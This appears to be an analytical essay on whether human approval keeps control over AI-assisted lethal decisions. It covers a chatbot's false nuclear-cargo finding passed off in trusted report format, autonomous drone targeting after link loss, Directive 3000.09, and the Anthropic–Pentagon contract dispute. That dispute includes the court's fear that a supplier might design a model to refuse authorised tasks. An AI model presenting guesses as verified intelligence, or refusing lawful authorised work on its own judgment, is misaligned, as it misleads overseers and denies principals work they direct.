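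The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when more experienced analysts checked the underlying information and found the mistake. The commanders called off the operation.

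This account rests on four people whom CNN did not name. One of them said the report had "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship doesn't always lead to fighting. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions.

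If the sources are right, the case is evidence for human review, because the analysts who stopped the operation did what an approver is supposed to do. But the analyst who used the chatbot and everyone who read the report and started planning were also human reviewers, and they missed the error. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that the AI had put its conclusion into the standard format that commanders are used to trusting. A reader of the report could not see that a chatbot had guessed at the cargo. The error emerged only when someone went back to the original material, with very little time left.

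### When approval works

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The cases and experiments suggest that approval can be enough under certain conditions, but a rule requiring someone to press a button does not guarantee those conditions.

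The approver needs enough time to do more than read the recommendation. The Tornado's attackers had a minute, and waiting would probably have saved the crew. An approver on a ship under attack by fast missiles doesn't have that time, so people have to make their judgement earlier, when they choose the system's mode and the area in which it may fire. Planners choosing fixed targets before a war can usually take longer, because a building like the school in Minab, which had stood there for years, won't move.

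Time is of little use without independent evidence, which comes from neither the machine nor the data it used. Petrov had the operators who could see no missiles, and the analysts who stopped the boarding had the original intelligence. In Minab, a recent satellite picture might have been enough. An army can also ask approvers to record their own view before they see the machine's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. This takes more work and removes some of the speed that made the machine attractive. Where the danger is an intruder, the evidence has to reach the approver through equipment the intruder doesn't control.

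A second person does not reliably catch the computer's errors. In another experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, people working in pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss events or follow bad advice from the computer. Participants who had learned about automation bias in training were less likely to follow wrong advice, but no more likely to notice events the computer had not flagged.

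Training should therefore include the machine's actual mistakes, and crews have to know what each of their orders will make the system do. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener spots them. An army could similarly plant false recommendations in exercises, which would keep approvers alert and measure d. As far as is publicly known, no army has measured d for strikes on people. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or the results would overstate how well approvers catch errors.

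Approvers also need the authority to refuse, and commanders who tolerate mistaken refusals. In another study, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Having to answer for speed would probably not have the same effect. If an officer has to explain every refusal but never an approval, agreeing with the machine is safer for the officer's career. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook during the alarm.

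## What follows for drone strikes and other lethal decisions

Most of the six premises, including the one about the human approver, depend on the situation, so the argument from failure is much stronger for some lethal decisions than for others. The table applies all six to five cases.

| Premise | Planned strike in a village | Drone that loses its link | Ship under missile attack | Attack limited to a trench | Nuclear launch |
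|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers malfunction | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Nobody can show enough reliability in advance | Holds | Holds if the drone picks a new target | Mostly fails | Holds in part | Holds |
| Enemies can make the system fail | Holds | Holds | Holds in part | Holds in part | Holds |
| Machine failures can be larger than human ones | Holds if many strikes share bad data | Holds if many drones share software | Holds in part | Mostly fails if the limits work | Holds |
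| Humans decide better | Unproven | Fails, because nobody can decide in time | Fails | Depends on who would attack instead | Unproven |
| A human approver would catch the error | Can hold | Fails | Mostly fails | Holds only before launch | Holds in part |

### A planned strike in a village

Suppose an army believes an enemy commander is staying in a village and plans to kill him with a drone. Other people live there, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The argument from failure is stronger in cases like this than anywhere else short of nuclear war.

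To show that software misidentifies fewer than one man in 100, testers would need about 300 error-free identifications in similar villages, and they would have to know who each man really was. The enemy can also interfere with identification, for instance by giving the commander's phone to somebody else. If the software relies on the same data for hundreds of names, one mistake in that data may lead to hundreds of wrong strikes.

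People might not choose better, as the Kabul strike showed. But planners usually have time to check the target against evidence that did not come from the machine. They also lose little by refusing, because the army can look for the commander again next week. These are good reasons to require a person's consent, and to call off the strike if that person can't confirm the target. They would be weaker if software built up a long record of correct identifications in such villages. They are also weaker when the man seems about to attack, though the Americans in Kabul wrongly believed that Zemari Ahmadi was.

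### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a pilot has marked an armoured vehicle on his screen, and jamming cuts the link to the drone five seconds before impact. The drone's designers have to decide in advance whether it will break off the attack, keep following the marked vehicle or look for a target by itself.

If the weapon keeps following the vehicle after the pilot loses contact, a person has already chosen the target. The software only has to track it, a narrow task that an army can test thousands of times. But the pilot can no longer change his mind. That hardly matters on an empty road, but it could matter in a market. A child running at four metres a second covers 20 metres in five seconds, and a pilot who could still see the street might have steered the weapon away.

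A drone becomes an autonomous weapon once it starts looking for a new target, and all the doubts about its reliability then apply. The enemy can also choose when and where this happens by jamming the drone's link to its human controller, perhaps over a place the enemy has filled with decoys or one where civilians are sheltering.

Ukraine may already have used drones like this. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a June 2026 report that ten drones lost contact with their operators, then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, killing Russian soldiers. The account comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, who had a commercial reason to advertise the technology.

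The following month, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. Homeland Security Newswire adds that the drone apparently had no antenna to communicate with an operator. If so, its designers had left out any link to a human controller, so there was none for jamming to cut. The deaths are also poor evidence of computer failure, because people sent the drone to the gas station and the software may have worked as intended.

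### A ship under missile attack

If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 700 metres a second, it arrives in about 36 seconds. Navies have therefore used automatic guns against missiles for more than forty years. When two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, its automatic gun was on standby and never fired. In 1991, a gun of the same type on the USS Jarrett, running in an automatic mode, fired at a cloud of decoy material that the battleship USS Missouri had released. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody.

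Reliability is easier to show in missile defense than in the village example. A navy can fire practice missiles at a test ship, and a missile's speed and path distinguish it from most other objects. Waiting for more information may also lead to more deaths than firing by mistake.

Suppose a missile would kill 200 sailors, while a mistaken shot at a friendly jet would kill its crew of two. If q is the probability that the approaching object is a missile, holding fire costs 200q lives on average and firing costs 2(1 − q). Firing costs fewer lives whenever

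200q > 2(1 − q), or q > 1/101,

which is about 1 per cent. If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, q has to exceed 290/490, or about 59 per cent. The laws of war do not reduce to this sum, but it explains why an automatic mode can be sensible in the middle of an ocean and reckless under a civilian air route. Designers can reduce the danger with a simple rule, such as never firing at anything slower than 400 metres a second. Airliners cruise at about 250. Such a rule would also spare slower missiles, so the captain would need another defence against those.

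A person still has to set the gun's mode beforehand, because approving each shot mostly adds delay.

### Wood's trench

In Nathan Wood's example of an autonomous weapon clearing an enemy trench, people also make their decisions earlier, before launch. Wood (2026) argues that the limits they set then on area, time and targets can give them meaningful control over a weapon they cannot recall. He calls some demands for supervision during the attack "bans in disguise", because no fully autonomous weapon could meet them.

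He compares such a weapon to an office thermostat that he can set only in the morning. Suppose it later cools the room while he has a visitor whose illness makes cold dangerous. He thinks he still controlled the thermostat and is at fault for forgetting the visitor. Similarly, a commander who sends a weapon into a trench remains responsible for what it does there.

If the trench holds no civilians, the weapon mainly has to stay inside it and stop on time. Even a proof that its code ensures both depends on accurate position data. If an enemy uses a false satellite signal to shift the weapon's calculated position by 200 metres, it may attack a farmhouse even though its code works as proved. The limits should therefore depend partly on equipment that false signals can't affect. Carrying little ammunition would limit the harm from any remaining errors.

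Wood's account is more convincing about responsibility than about the men in the trench, because a commander who accepts the blame does not save a man who tries to surrender after the launch. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith. That is reasonable when asking whether the weapon has a lawful use, but less so when deciding whether to permit it generally, because an army that wants results may describe a street as a trench.

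### A nuclear launch

Early-warning computers malfunctioned in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and a mistaken launch could kill millions. Testing can't provide much reassurance that an automatic system would avoid one. By the rule of three, showing that the system would launch in response to fewer than one in 1,000 false alarms would take 3,000 realistic false alarms without a launch. Testers could simulate that many, but they would have to think of the causes themselves, and Soviet engineers had not anticipated the sunlight on high clouds that set off the 1983 false alarm.

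Nobody has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, which is reassuring, but the record is short. Even ten serious false alarms without a launch would be consistent with a human error rate of up to 26 per cent. A better reason to leave the decision to people is that they can wait. A ship that waits for the missile to arrive may lose its crew, but a country with nuclear submarines at sea can still retaliate after being hit, so its leaders can treat doubt as a reason to hold back.

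Some analysts want to automate more of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that faster missiles were leaving an American president too little time to respond, and that an automated response could preserve deterrence. If a president knew that retaliation was certain, he might also feel less pressure to act on an early warning. But submarines that can survive an attack offer much the same assurance, without the risk of an automated system starting a war over a false alarm.

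In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp use Petrov's case to support a more limited proposal. They expect armies to field fully autonomous weapons and want commanders to be able to override them. They would hold officers responsible for unjustified overrides, but not for reasonable ones that turn out badly. Officers would need to trust that distinction, because fear of punishment would make them slow to override the machine.

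### When the answer changes

Changing one fact in any of these cases can change the answer. If the enemy commander leaves the village and drives alone across a desert, a misidentification still kills the wrong man, but it no longer endangers the neighbours. If the ship's radar detects the supposed missile ten minutes away, the officers have time to check whether it is an airliner. Many more mistakes are tolerable if a weapon releases a net instead of a warhead. If the enemy has no jammers, an army has less reason to let a drone finish its attack alone.

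Time pressure weakens the case for a human approver, who can't do much in the time available, but it doesn't make the machine more reliable. When the people and the machine are both likely to be wrong, an army can often choose not to attack. The planners of the village strike have that choice, and a government facing an uncertain nuclear alarm usually does, but the ship's captain may not.

### What the Pentagon requires

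The main American rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate" undefined. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander who studies an area, sets limits and launches a weapon might comply without seeing the target. The directive could therefore permit Wood's trench.

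Its testing rules require realistic tests of the hardware and software against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get further instructions from its operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get instructions, so it would have to end the attack unless it could stay within those limits.

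Designers must protect systems against tampering and intrusion to a degree appropriate to the harm an attacker could cause. For systems that use AI, the armed services must also make the software resilient against spoofing and other deliberate deception. Controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such controls might have helped the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003.

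Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three officials again before troops receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The directive sets no numerical failure rate, but it has the under secretary for research oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

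The exemptions broadly fit the five cases. A ship's defences can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them, they attack only equipment such as missiles, and they defend a crew against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. A similar exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify, because holding fire risks only a machine, while firing by mistake could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

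### Did the January memo drop human judgment?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a Pentagon memo in January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Yet press reports in September still cited Directive 3000.09 as American policy.

As far as the public record shows, Directive 3000.09's requirement for human judgment still stands. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department. The unclassified text neither mentions the directive nor cancels the requirement. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update of the Pentagon's definitions, which suggests that Hegseth had not scrapped them.

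Human Rights Watch nevertheless had reason to worry. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not imposed by statute, and the directive is only departmental policy. He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, and referred to a classified annex. The public can't tell whether any of this has weakened the rule for a particular weapon.

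The conflict over testing is clearer, because Hegseth wanted the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new model may change a weapon's algorithms enough that the directive requires a new senior review and new trials. Thirty days is very little time for that, unless the model does a minor job or the board waives the requirement. Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but he did not ask them to report how often it fails.

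MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. The Pentagon therefore requires human approval when AI changes a weapon's safety-critical software, but not necessarily for each of the weapon's attacks. This makes some sense, because a reviewer can spend a week on a piece of code, while an operator may have much less time to decide on an attack.

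### Ten projects under review

GAO published a survey on 14 October 2026 that gave a rare view of how developers follow such policies. It questioned ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. The projects included systems that identify targets automatically. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects.

WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. That may be a good sign, because a team that found no risks may not have looked. It is more worrying that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Without monitoring, an army can't learn how often a machine fails in the field or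 notice when the failure rate rises.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, so a project can fall short of them without breaking Directive 3000.09. But the office that helps developers apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and to define the oversight office's duties more clearly.

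### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began before Hegseth's memo. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department started using the company's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September, the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

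In January, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put the term "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services. He said the department needed models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

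Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops show, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". He also said that he had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that it had not accepted.

The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to take people out of targeting decisions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Michael had a point about authority, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. But Anthropic wanted the limit in writing, and the Pentagon's assurance about targeting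 was only a statement of intent. Because the human-judgment rule is only policy, a contract permitting any lawful use would not bind the department to keep it.

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for his two restrictions. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better software would only make more pressing. He called partially autonomous weapons vital, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. His objection to fully autonomous weapons therefore lapses if the models become reliable enough and the safeguards exist. Someone who believes that no machine may decide to kill a person would still object to a perfect one. Amodei's statement does not specify an acceptable error rate, so people could later disagree about whether the models have reached it. His objection is to frontier models, so it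 hardly applies to the automatic gun on a ship.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one statute and found that the department violated the company's right to free speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the rulings differed because the statute in the California case concerns sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary",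 while the one in the Washington case covers "any person".

The majority's reasoning in Washington resembles the argument from compromise, except that the feared tampering would come from the supplier rather than an enemy. The judges wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant. A commander who needs a system at a critical moment may regard a refusal as a failure, while Anthropic sees it as a safeguard working as designed. Neither ruling settled whether frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

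On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, the California injunction against the other designation remains in force, and the rest of the federal government may still use Anthropic's products.

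### Britain, China and the United Nations

The British officials considering whether to let machines choose targets have so far argued that an enemy with no human in the loop may act faster, which makes keeping one a greater disadvantage. That is not evidence that the British machine would hit the right target. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes, and that a senior American special operations officer urged troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

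Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their political statement did not define control or provide for inspections. It also left open how far the people in control may rely on computer warnings of an attack, which was the problem in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Still, it covers the decision in which a mistake would be worst and testing is least able to rule one out.

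The talks under the UN weapons convention had to cover weapons ranging from missile interceptors to drones that hunt people. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the report contained possible elements of an international instrument but did not settle the instrument's legal form. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Such a protocol could set different rules for missile interceptors and for drones that hunt people.

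More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Russia worked to block stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few could stop the rest. The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as reported in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The states agreed only to continue work on a possible instrument until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant step but admitted that it fell short of what Guterres had wanted. Until the states agree on more, each government will decide for itself, within the existing laws of war, how reliable an autonomous weapon has to be.
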